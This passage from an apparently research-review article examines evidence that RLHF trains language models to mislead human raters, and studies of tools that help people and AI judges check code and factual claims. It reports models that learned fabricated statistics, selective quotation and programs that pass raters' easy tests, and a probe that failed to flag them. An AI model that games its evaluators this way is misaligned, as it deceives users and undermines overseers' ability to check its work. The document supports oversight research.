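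These readers used every second they had and the programmers used 93% of their ten minutes, whereas Parrish and colleagues' judges usually stopped well before time ran out. Both groups would probably have used more time if they had been given it, but it is unclear whether that would have helped. The programmers spent 18 seconds longer per program on the trained model's work, presumably because it took longer to understand, and they made more mistakes.

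Raters on the reading task also more often judged wrong answers right with 100% confidence. On the programming task, the increase in wrong answers judged right was mainly at 75% confidence, even though the pay scheme favored claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues suggest that the programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

### What made the wrong answers convincing

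The starting model already invented evidence, but judging by raters' comments, it did so more skillfully after training. On one question, about redirecting funds toward open-access journals, the starting model defended the wrong answer with loose general reasoning. The trained model defended the same answer with a long quotation full of economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues class as fabricated, and a rater agreed because of the "statement and statistics".

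Other answers quoted the passage selectively. Asked what the Belphins were in a science fiction story, both models wrongly said they were an alien race, when they were robots. A rater noticed that the starting model's quotation did not support its claim, but the rater who read the trained model's quotations found them convincing. Selective quotation is harder to catch than invented evidence because a rater who looks up the quoted sentence will find it in the passage.

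Many of the starting model's wrong answers were easy to spot because they argued for one option and then switched to the other. The trained model argued for the same option throughout. It also made fewer obvious errors about cause and effect, and those that remained were harder to notice. Raters had relied on incoherence to detect errors, and training made wrong answers more coherent without correcting them. Similarly, the trained model's faulty programs often passed every test that a rater wrote.

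Wen and colleagues tried to detect flawed programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity instead of its words. The probe scored 99.3%, where chance gives 50%, on programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed ones on cue. On programs from Wen and colleagues' own model, it did little better than chance.

### A run rewarded for being right

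To test whether the flawed reward caused the effect, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. Raters judged outputs on 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness rose this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than before. The programmers also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

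The reading half of this comparison is harder to interpret. The reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training did not reward better arguments, and raters often found the arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure". Because "unsure" never counts as approval, an unconvincing argument keeps the false positive rate down whether or not the rater has detected a mistake. The run supports the claim that the imperfect rewards taught the models to convince raters, but it is weaker evidence on whether raters can recognize mistakes in a model that has learned both to be right and to argue well.

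### What the critics found in the code

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), published in ICLR's blog track, began as an attempt to build on the experiment. Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward and, as in the original, reward rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B in 88.5% of cases, which Wen and colleagues had not known.

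The cause seemed to be that the model rarely received enough of the story to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut each story off after at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 88.6% of the shortened training stories and 86.4% of the shortened validation stories as lacking enough information to settle the question. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 could take in only 4,096 tokens, but the code cut more than that limit required.

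The reward models had even less information, because they scored each argument using only the question and the two options, without the story. They couldn't penalize an invented quotation because they had no text to compare it with, but they could reward an argument for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues think that when a model can't find the answer and its judge can't check it, training can teach the model little except how to sound plausible.

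They also object, slightly too strongly, that the paper never disclosed these choices. A table in Wen and colleagues' appendix lists the inputs to the reading model and the task-specific reward model, and the passage is not among them. But few readers would have inferred the problem from that table, and the main text describes the pipeline as standard.

Chandna and colleagues then changed three things. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to distinguish quotations that matched the story from those that didn't. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, where the original had stayed at around 50%. (A training curve in their appendix has it going from 36% to 70%, with an early dip while the model learned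 the required format.)

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues brought back the shortened stories and the reward model without access to the story, but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story clearly matters a great deal for learning to answer correctly. Yet accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which is how they define reward hacking. This contradicts their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, because the text was still missing in this run. Either the change of model or the change of instructions was enough to remove the reward hacking, but they did not test which. Each run with full stories took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had an academic budget.

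Their definition is also narrow. Correctness in the original general-reward run fell by only 1.8 points; more worryingly, raters approved more wrong answers. A model whose accuracy stayed at chance while its arguments became more convincing would mislead people just as effectively without meeting the definition. Only human raters could have shown whether this happened in the run with shortened stories, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study for any of their runs.

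The case against the programming result is weaker. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The programming reward also partly reflected correctness, since it ran each program on two real tests.

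### The reply

Chandna and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong includes a response from the original researchers. They describe their experiment as a model organism, a term borrowed from biology for a system built to study a problem under controlled conditions. By their account, they included the flaws in the rewards deliberately but did not design the model to mislead people. They never prompted it to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception as such.

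They defend shortening the texts as common in popular training software, and say that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still face the problem. They hid the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate a person without time to check a long document, as earlier QuALITY experiments had done with judges. They accept that intentionality is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

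The defense of the reward model is only partly convincing. Parrish and colleagues' judges did well above chance after at most 90 seconds with a story, so their ratings would carry some information about the truth. A reward model that never receives the story gets almost none of that information. The judges in the earlier experiments also had other help. Chandna and colleagues point out that some of them watched a debate between two sides, and that a program marked which quotations really came from the story.

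The description as a model organism is hard to reconcile with the paper, which contrasts its "standard, innocuous practices" with other studies that provoke misbehavior on purpose. Still, a badly built pipeline can mislead people without anyone intending it to. Developers do make such mistakes. Wen and colleagues, for example, failed to notice that their model nearly always answered B.

### What survives the critique

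The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF, competently done, makes a model better at misleading raters without making it better at the task. The evidence from the reading task comes from a pipeline that gave the model little chance to improve. The 24-point increase is a poor basis for predicting what a commercial training run would do. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how often and how strongly standard training leads models to do so.

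The shortened stories were a fault in training, but the raters had the reference passage itself. The 35 raters, who were screened and reasonably paid, had three minutes with the passage and could have found the contradicting sentence if they had reached it. They approved 65% to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers. These rates are usable evidence of how well people resist a convincing wrong answer, however it was produced, just as Michael and colleagues' human consultants were useful although no training process had produced them.

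Even so, the numbers come from a particular kind of wrong answer. A model without the relevant part of the story has to make up an answer, and some of its quotations will be invented. A simple program that searches the story for each quotation would catch those. A better model with the full text would be wrong less often, but its wrong answers might rely on real quotations, which the program would not catch. The original rates could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to current systems.

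The corrected run can't settle this, because its 72% accuracy doesn't show how persuasive the 28% of answers that were wrong were. If raters had approved wrong answers from Chandna and colleagues' model at the rates in the original study, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after, the number of answers both wrong and approved would have fallen from about 24 to about 20 in every 100. Users would have accepted fewer errors overall, but each remaining error would have been much harder to catch, so both sides could claim to be right.

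Nobody appears to have repeated the human study with a repaired pipeline. The nearest later work is *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compared an AI assistant before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of its responses got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48% over the starting model. On a test called Marketplace, the assistant also produced more of all four kinds of misleading language the study tracked: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means creating a false impression with true statements. This supports the general direction of Wen and colleagues' result in a different setting. But the study measured only the language of the responses and how well they were liked. It doesn't give a false positive rate, which would require raters to approve or reject answers already known to be true or false.

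### Why the programmers' lower error rate is hard to interpret

The programmers had technical training, a way to run code and more time than the readers, and they approved fewer wrong outputs both before and after RLHF. But the two groups also differed in almost every other way, so these three advantages may not explain the gap.

| | Reading | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Output | An answer with an argument for it | A program |
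| Raters | 35 experienced readers | 10 students who program in Python |
| Dropped in screening | 10 of 45 | 10 of 20 |
| Time limit | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Evidence at hand | The passage | The problem and the means to run the code |
| Pay per verdict | $1.50 or $3 | $1 to $9 |
| False positive rate, after training | 65.1% and 70.2% | 47.9% |

The time limits are not comparable either. The three minutes allowed for a QuALITY story are a fifth or less of the time a reader needs for the whole story. Nobody measured how long these programmers would have needed to check a program thoroughly, so their ten minutes may have been a larger or smaller share of the time required. The two tasks also define "wrong" differently. A program counts as wrong if it fails a single test, and a rater may approve it after watching it work on five inputs. A wrong reading answer contradicts the story, and a single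 sentence from the story may be enough to show that it is wrong.

Another difference is that the reading model wrote an argument for its answer, while the programming model supplied only code. Some of the gap between the groups could therefore come from the persuasive text rather than from the raters' tools or training.

In the programming experiment, raters with relevant skills, ten minutes and the ability to run code still approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. They might have approved more without the tools or with less time, but we can't tell because every programmer had the same tools and time limit.

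Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary their raters' ability. They also asked raters only to judge whether outputs were correct, and suggest that more detailed feedback might be more reliable.

The missing comparison would not require any new training. Fresh raters could judge the existing outputs in three minutes or thirty, with or without a tool that checks quotations. For the outputs that are programs, the raters could be students or professional engineers. Giving one group thirty minutes for each of the two models' answers to 200 reading questions would take at most 200 hours, somewhat more than the original study's 150. At $45 an hour, about the middle of the original pay range, each condition would cost at most $9,000. Because every group would judge the same outputs, faults in the original training would not bias the comparison between groups, though they would still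 limit how far the results apply to other models.

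## Experiments that help people run the code they are judging

A rater who reads a program has to predict what it will do. Running it on an input shows what it does on that input but reveals little about other inputs, which is why *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls testing "inherently incomplete." Running code protects a rater only if the rater picks an input that triggers the fault and recognizes the result as wrong. Researchers have built tools to help with each step.

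### What a few passing tests prove

Suppose a program gives wrong output on a share q of all inputs, and a rater tries k inputs at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − q, so the chance that at least one test exposes it is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Share of inputs on which the program fails | 2 tests | 5 tests | 34 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 97% | over 99.9% | 5 |
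| 20% | 36% | 67% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 83% | 59 |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 29% | 299 |

With 2.4 tests per program, the average in the pilot by Wen and colleagues, a program that fails on a fifth of inputs would go undetected more than half the time. Only 27% of the 116 people surveyed for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reported using unit tests on AI-written code. The column for 34 tests matches the average size of the answer key in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. A program that fails on only 1% of inputs would usually pass all 34 tests and be labeled correct.

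The formula assumes that the rater recognizes every wrong output. If the rater recognizes only a share r of them, qr replaces q in the formula. With q at 20% and r at 80%, five tests expose the fault 58% of the time instead of 67%.

The formula also assumes random inputs, and people don't choose inputs at random. Good testers try empty lists, extreme values and awkward combinations, so they do better than the formula predicts. Someone who tries five similar inputs may learn little more than they would from one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. One of its functions mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to pairs of numbers, x and y. The project's unit test covers only data in which both x and y are missing, so a repair that still failed when only one was missing could pass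 every time.

### How faulty programs passed the raters' tests

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, one rater wrote four tests, saw the trained model's program pass them all and declared it correct with 100% confidence. The program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. If the rater had drawn four tests at random from the benchmark, the program would have had about a 0.5% chance (0.268^4) of passing all four.

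Wen and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and an event that rare could happen once by luck among a hundred or so wrong programs. They also show similar cases. One program passed all three of a rater's tests but only 32.6% of the benchmark's, and another passed three of a rater's tests but only 44.7% of the benchmark's. If the three tests had been drawn at random from the benchmark, the chances of passing them all would have been about 3% and 9%. The raters' tests were evidently much easier than the benchmark's, at least for programs from the trained model. Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test a rater wrote.

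Much of this difference arose because the training reward depended only on the two simplest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues counted a test as simpler if more of the starting model's sample programs passed it. Raters also favored easy inputs, so training improved the programs mainly on the kinds of inputs raters would try. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose a program fails 73% of the benchmark's tests but only 5% of the simple inputs that raters tend to try. Four random benchmark tests would expose it more than 99% of the time, while four simple inputs would do so 19% of the time.

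The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, the small named pieces programmers usually divide their code into, and more complicated branching. For one problem, the starting model's wrong program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed 32.6%. The starting model's program was clear enough that its rater saw it left out a condition and rejected it without relying on tests. The trained model's program was too tangled to follow, so its rater wrote three tests instead of relying on reading the code, and approved the program when it passed them all.

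Raters also used a shortcut: they searched the code for lines likely to crash on unusual input, such as one that reads the item two places back in a list even at the start of the list. This stopped working on the trained model, which wrote fewer such lines. On a problem about giving change to people in a cinema queue, a rater spotted such a line in the starting model's program. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such line and passed all five of the rater's tests.

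### Showing what happens inside a run

Someone who runs a program usually sees only its final output. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested an editor that shows the values of variables beside each line and updates them as the programmer types. Eight of the 17 participants, who were mostly students, had this display. The other nine used the same editor without it, but could still run the code with a button and add print statements to see intermediate values. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of making runs easier to inspect, not the benefit of being able to run code.

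Participants had ten minutes for each of two tasks. Each task came with five AI suggestions, which the researchers had collected from GitHub's Copilot and OpenAI's text-davinci-003. One task was to find the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a string and, if several pairs tied, to return the one that comes first alphabetically. None of its suggestions was right. The other task was to compute statistics from a table about dogs, and two of its suggestions were right.

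All six failures occurred in the group without the display. On the letter task, three people submitted a program without noticing that it handled ties wrongly. On the table task, three people ran out of time before they finished judging the suggestions.

This is weak evidence because the groups were small. If the display made no difference, three failures would still all fall in the same group about 21% of the time, which is the p = .206 that Ferdowsi and colleagues report for each task. One person failed both tasks, so the six failures came from five people. All five were in the same group of nine, and nobody in the other group of eight failed. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. But Ferdowsi and colleagues did not make this comparison, and the comparison treats running out of time like approving a wrong answer. Only the three failures on the letter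 task are evidence about whether raters are misled.

The behavior of those three people is more informative. One never ran the code. The other two each ran a single suggestion on the string that came with the task and didn't notice that two pairs were tied. One of them had picked a suggestion partly for its comments, which wrongly described the code as resolving ties alphabetically, a small example of persuadability. Five of the eight people with the display found the fault by looking at intermediate values, compared with one in the other group.

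The researchers had supplied a string that contained a tie, so participants already had a good test and only had to notice the error it exposed. With a string that had no tie, the display would have shown nothing wrong. The display didn't make people significantly faster on either task. On the table task, people with the display reported less effort and frustration, and spent a median of 14% of their time reading the suggestions, compared with 30% for those without it. On the letter task, their workload was no lower. The display needs a complete program and a small example to run it on, which limits its use on large projects.

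### Letting a program choose the tests

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, addressed the choice of inputs. Their system, TiCoder, asks a language model for several candidate programs and several tests. It runs every test on every candidate, then asks the user whether the most useful test should pass. If a candidates pass a test and b fail it, the test's score is

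min(a, b) / max(a, b).

A test that every candidate passes scores zero, because it can't separate them. A test that half the candidates pass scores 1, and the user's answer eliminates half of them whether it is yes or no. With even splits, seven answers would reduce 100 candidates to one.

This method avoids easy inputs on which all the candidates agree, the kind that misled Wen and colleagues' raters. But if every candidate makes the same mistake, no test can separate them, so TiCoder has no basis for choosing a test that would expose it.

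Fakhoury and colleagues tested the system with 15 Python programmers. Lahiri, one of the researchers, later described them as professional developers, but the study lists nine of the 15 as academics. Each person judged five programs for each of three short problems, with up to 15 minutes per problem. Four of the five were faulty programs by GPT-3.5-turbo and one was correct. Participants had to say whether any program was correct and, if so, which one.

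For one problem, participants simply saw all five programs. For another, they first said whether each of two tests should pass, and TiCoder removed the programs that contradicted their answers. For the third, they saw only the test inputs and supplied the correct outputs. The researchers varied which problem went with which method.

| | No tests | Approve or reject tests | Supply the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
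| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = .001), and so were both reductions in workload. The rise to 64% and the time savings were not. The numbers are small. The averages of 40%, 84% and 64% would fit 6 correct answers out of 15, 11 out of 13 and 11 out of 17, respectively.

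Some of the improvement came from having fewer programs to judge. People who answered the test questions correctly had three or four programs left, so a random guess would have been right 25% to 33% of the time instead of 20%. That difference is far too small to explain the 44-point improvement. The tests also gave people concrete examples of what the program should do, which helped them understand problems they had found confusing.

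People made mistakes about the tests too. One problem asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the right answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. After a mistake like this, TiCoder deletes the correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a test when they are unsure. It's not clear whether people would have noticed the error in a test that gave 3 as the answer, though on another problem TiCoder showed tests with wrong outputs and everyone rejected them.

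More time did not make up for a lack of good tests. Across the study, time spent had almost no correlation with correctness (r = 0.016). On one problem, three people without TiCoder's tests chose three different wrong programs. One ran nothing, and the other two wrote tests that didn't expose the bug. Still, one participant traced every program by hand and then ran it, and was slow but right on all three problems.

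The researchers also selected problems where the tests would eliminate one or two faulty programs. To see whether TiCoder could find such tests more generally, they ran it on 427 short problems and used each problem's reference solution to answer the questions. After one yes-or-no answer, the share of problems on which GPT-4-32k's top-ranked program was correct rose from 67% to 82%. Fakhoury and colleagues treat such gains as an upper bound, because the reference solution's answers are always correct, whereas a person might misjudge a test.

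Both user studies used models that are several generations old, and current models rarely fail on problems this short. The studies are still informative about how people check code, but the benefit may be larger or smaller with current models. If the faults that remain in current models' code affect fewer inputs, a few random tests will miss more of them, and well-chosen tests would be more valuable. People may also find those faults harder to recognize.

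### AI judges that can run code

AI judges, like human raters, can use tools. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built a judge that picks the better of two answers. When it assesses that a tool would help, it runs code or searches the web to check the claims in each answer. Otherwise it relies on an ordinary AI judge. The underlying models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. The table gives the share of pairs on which the judge agreed with the gold label. Guessing would give 50%.

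| Task and judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Hard programming, GPT-3.5-turbo | 31% | 71% |
| Hard programming, GPT-4o with detailed instructions | 38% | 72% |
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with brief instructions | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with detailed instructions | 78% | 80% |
| Hard school mathematics | Varied; the best ordinary judge beat every judge with tools | About 56% |
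| Easy programming, GPT-4-class judges | Over 97% | Up to 9 points lower |
| General chat and safety | Varied | At worst about 2 points lower |

The hard programming problems came from APPS, the benchmark that Wen and colleagues used. Each pair contained a correct solution from the benchmark and a GPT-4 program that failed. Without tools, the judges preferred the wrong program in most pairs, which is worse than chance. Findeis and colleagues suspect that AI judges favor text that resembles their own. Whatever the cause, something about the programs' appearance misled the judges, and running the code largely corrected for it.

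Even with tools, the judges were wrong on more than a quarter of these pairs. An AI system wrote and ran the tests and passed on only its conclusion. Like human raters, it had the problem of choosing which inputs to test. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 of the judges' mistakes. In 18 of them, the judge was wrong both with and without tools, and in nine of the 30, the system had chosen an unsuitable tool.

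Tools can also do harm, as they did on easy programming problems. The ordinary judges were nearly always right on these, and Findeis and colleagues think that running the code may have introduced errors. On long factual answers, most of the improvement came from better instructions, which raised GPT-4o's agreement with the gold labels from 63% to 78%. Adding search raised it by only two more points. Three non-expert human annotators agreed with the gold labels on 77% of the pairs they did not call a tie. The best tool-using judges were slightly more accurate than these annotators, but the experiment doesn't show how much the same tools would have helped the annotators.

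### Agents whose work passes the checks

An AI coding agent edits files itself, runs the available tests and presents the result as finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation with 36 people who had at least basic Python skills. Each person used an agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the last two, it had a planted fault that the checks did not cover. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

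The researchers recorded the outcome of 71 tasks with a hidden fault. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of them, or 39%.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in general ways, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the actual fault | 5 |
| Obtained evidence of the fault but did not recognize it | 5 |
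| Recognized the fault but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

The person never recognized the fault in 39 tasks (55%), shown in the first four rows. That share is the study's closest equivalent to a false positive rate. It is somewhat higher than the 48% for Wen and colleagues' programmers after training, but the tasks and faults differed too much for a fair comparison.

People went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often with tests that could not expose the fault. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the planted fault made it ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Once people had a test result that exposed the fault, they recognized it in 30 of 35 cases (86%). Choosing what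 to test was a much bigger obstacle than interpreting the result.

Participants were usually confident even when the fault remained, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 tasks. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. This difference doesn't by itself show that larger time budgets would help, because people who find a fault also need time to fix it, so the extra minutes may partly be a result of success. Skill seemed to matter, although the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults, and the six beginners fixed 17%.

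After participants saw their results on the first three tasks, the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They went beyond the required checks about as often as before (91% of tasks, compared with 92%), but more of their tests were relevant. The improvement could have come from the feedback or simply from practice. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

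Everyone could run the code, so this experiment can't show how many more faults people would have missed without that option. The tasks were also limited to single functions. Success ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the average depends heavily on which faults the researchers planted.

### Larger projects

In real projects, a program that passes its tests may still be unacceptable. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, that AI agents wrote for open-source software. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 of these changes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, cautions that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback,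 as a human developer would. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025. Automatic tests capture only part of what makes code good, so the share rejected is not an estimate of how many changes gave wrong results.

Tests may prove even less when an agent also writes them. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that such tests no longer give independent evidence. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports on agents' repairs to slow software that project maintainers had accepted. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the unrepaired code, so a reviewer who saw them pass would have learned nothing about whether the repair worked. Reviewers can detect this problem with little effort by running a new test on the old code.

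AI reviewers that can explore and run a project find many bugs but miss a substantial share. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, caught 80% of the bugs that people had found before accepting a change and 64% of those that people had found only afterward. It did worse on bugs that require reasoning about distant parts of the code. The test can't include bugs that nobody found, so the true share caught could be lower.

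Human trials on realistic changes are scarcer. In *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026), ten experienced researchers and developers judged whether there was enough evidence to approve a change. They saw either plain fragments of source code or one of two more organized presentations. They gave 18 correct answers out of 20 with the fragments and 20 out of 20 with each of the others. Both wrong answers came from one person, who had still correctly concluded that the code needed repair. The cases were too easy to reveal much difference between the presentations, and the study did not test the effect of access to tools.

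*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) outlines a larger experiment that has not yet been run. Developers will review either an agent's code changes alone or the changes plus the original prompt, a short rationale or the full record of the agent's session. The researchers will measure defects found, false positives, correct decisions and review time. The four conditions differ in what reviewers can read, so the experiment will not show how much running the changed code helps them.

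## Experiments that give raters search results or web access

Raters can check a factual claim by looking it up in text that the model did not write, which is the closest equivalent to running code. They have to find the right page, read it and decide whether to believe it. In some experiments a program retrieves passages in advance, and in others people search the open web themselves.

### Passages, explanations or both

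Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared how well retrieved passages and an AI's explanations help people check facts. They took 200 claims, half of them true, from a dataset of claims written to fool people. Checking each claim required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims true or false, with no time limit.

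Sixteen people saw only the claims. Another 16 also got the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a retrieval program ranked as most relevant, about 1,900 words. A third group instead got a short explanation by GPT-3.5-turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT, that gave a verdict on the claim and reasons for it. A fourth group got two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. The last group got both the paragraphs and the single explanation. The model wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs, and the verdict in the single explanation was right for 78% of the claims.

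| What people saw besides the claim | Accuracy, all claims | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

The last two columns group the claims by whether the single explanation gave the right verdict, and the grouping is the same for people who never saw that explanation. Figures marked "about" are weighted averages of those two columns.

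An accuracy of 35% on a true-or-false question means that people gave the explanation's wrong verdict 65% of the time, which is close to a false positive rate. People who saw only the claim gave the same wrong verdict 51% of the time, so the explanation turned about 14 in every 100 judgments from right to wrong. This difference measures persuadability fairly cleanly, because both groups judged the same claims and only one read the model's explanation.

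People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. Of the people who didn't have the passages and weren't misled by a wrong explanation, 41% had noticed that it contradicted itself. One explanation, for example, rejected a claim about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave facts that confirmed it. Contradictions may become a less useful warning sign, since Wen and colleagues' model contradicted itself less after training.

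Arguments for both sides raised accuracy to 56% where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it by 14 points where that explanation was right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The supporting explanation gave his rank as third and the opposing one gave it as fifth, so a reader without a source could only pick the side that sounded better.

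Adding the passages to the explanation raised people's accuracy on these claims from 35% to 43%, a rise that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Si and colleagues write in their introduction that the combination significantly reduced over-reliance, but this test, from their results section, does not support that claim. Accuracy was also 11 points lower with the combination than with passages alone, though this difference has a standard error of about 8 points and could be due to chance too.

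### Why equal averages hide unequal persuadability

Overall, raters were about equally accurate with passages (73%) and with explanations (74%). Compared with passages, explanations raised accuracy by 8 points on the 78% of claims where the explanation was right and lowered it by 19 points on the 22% where it was wrong. The gains and losses nearly cancel only because of how often this model was right.

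If people's accuracy in the two columns stayed the same, explanations and passages would give about the same average accuracy for a model that was right 70% of the time. Explanations' 8-point advantage when the model was right would offset passages' 19-point advantage when it was wrong (0.70 × 8 ≈ 0.30 × 19). For a model that was right 95% of the time, people would score 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would prefer explanations more strongly as the model improved, even though raters who saw them would still accept 65% of its mistakes.

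A rater who agreed with every explanation without reading it would score 78%, slightly higher than any of the five groups. That rater would be useless for training because they would approve every wrong answer.

### What the protection cost in time

People took 2.53 minutes per claim with passages, 1.01 minutes with the explanation and 2.7 minutes with both. Replacing the explanation with passages added about a minute and a half per claim, which costs roughly 35 cents at the study's minimum pay of $14 an hour.

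The extra time per error caught is much higher, because most explanations were right. With passages instead of the explanation, people took 152 more minutes per 100 claims and rejected about four more wrong verdicts, or one for every 36 extra minutes. They also misjudged about six more claims that the explanation got right. If the model had been wrong only 5% of the time, each additional error caught would have taken 160 extra minutes. With both passages and the explanation, it would have taken about 96 extra minutes at the original error rate, if the 8-point gain is real.

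Most of the remaining errors seem to come from how people read the paragraphs rather than from what was retrieved. The ten paragraphs contained every sentence needed for 81.5% of the claims. If people had always judged those claims correctly, and had done no better on the rest than people with no help, they would have scored 92% instead of 73%. Among people who had both aids and still rejected a correct explanation, 38% had misinterpreted the evidence and 29% hadn't had enough of it. One of them read the false claim that the Bee Gees toured eleven times, found only a couple of tours in the articles, and still judged the claim true.

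When the retrieval program missed some of the needed sentences, the model and the reader both did worse, and the explanation's accuracy fell from 80% to 68%. A rater who checks a model against the same incomplete passages may therefore find no evidence of the mistake.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

Si and colleagues discouraged people from searching the web, and nobody needed to spend long on a claim. In the second of the two studies in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people much more time and full web access. They recruited 106 English-speaking freelancers in the United Kingdom who had done well enough on a small trial version of the task. Over several weeks, each person answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language.

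For every question, people first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time" (it was right 75% of the time), and gave a second estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without a chatbot, they gave a final estimate. They recorded their screens throughout.

About half of the people also got research guidance, a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested looking into. In one case, people had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The options differed in only one word, which meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. GPT-4's top suggestions were to look up those two words, which would have been enough to choose correctly. But experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to help a non-expert.

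| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer, then research | 74% | 4 points |
| AI answer and guidance, then research | 73% | 6 points |
| Research only (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |
| Accepting every AI answer | 75% | |

The guidance made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.19). In the first wave of 67 people, those who received it were slightly less accurate, at 72% against 74% (p = 0.027). This difference disappeared in the second wave, where people earned a $15 bonus for each right answer and were told they could take longer, though few did.

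The 106 people earned about $89,000 in base pay, at $17.50 per question, for judgments that were no more accurate than GPT-4's answers. Their scores varied little, which suggests that most of them ended up agreeing with GPT-4. If each person had an independent 74% chance of answering each of the 48 questions correctly, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The control group's standard deviation was only 4 points, as expected if people were mostly right and wrong on the same questions.

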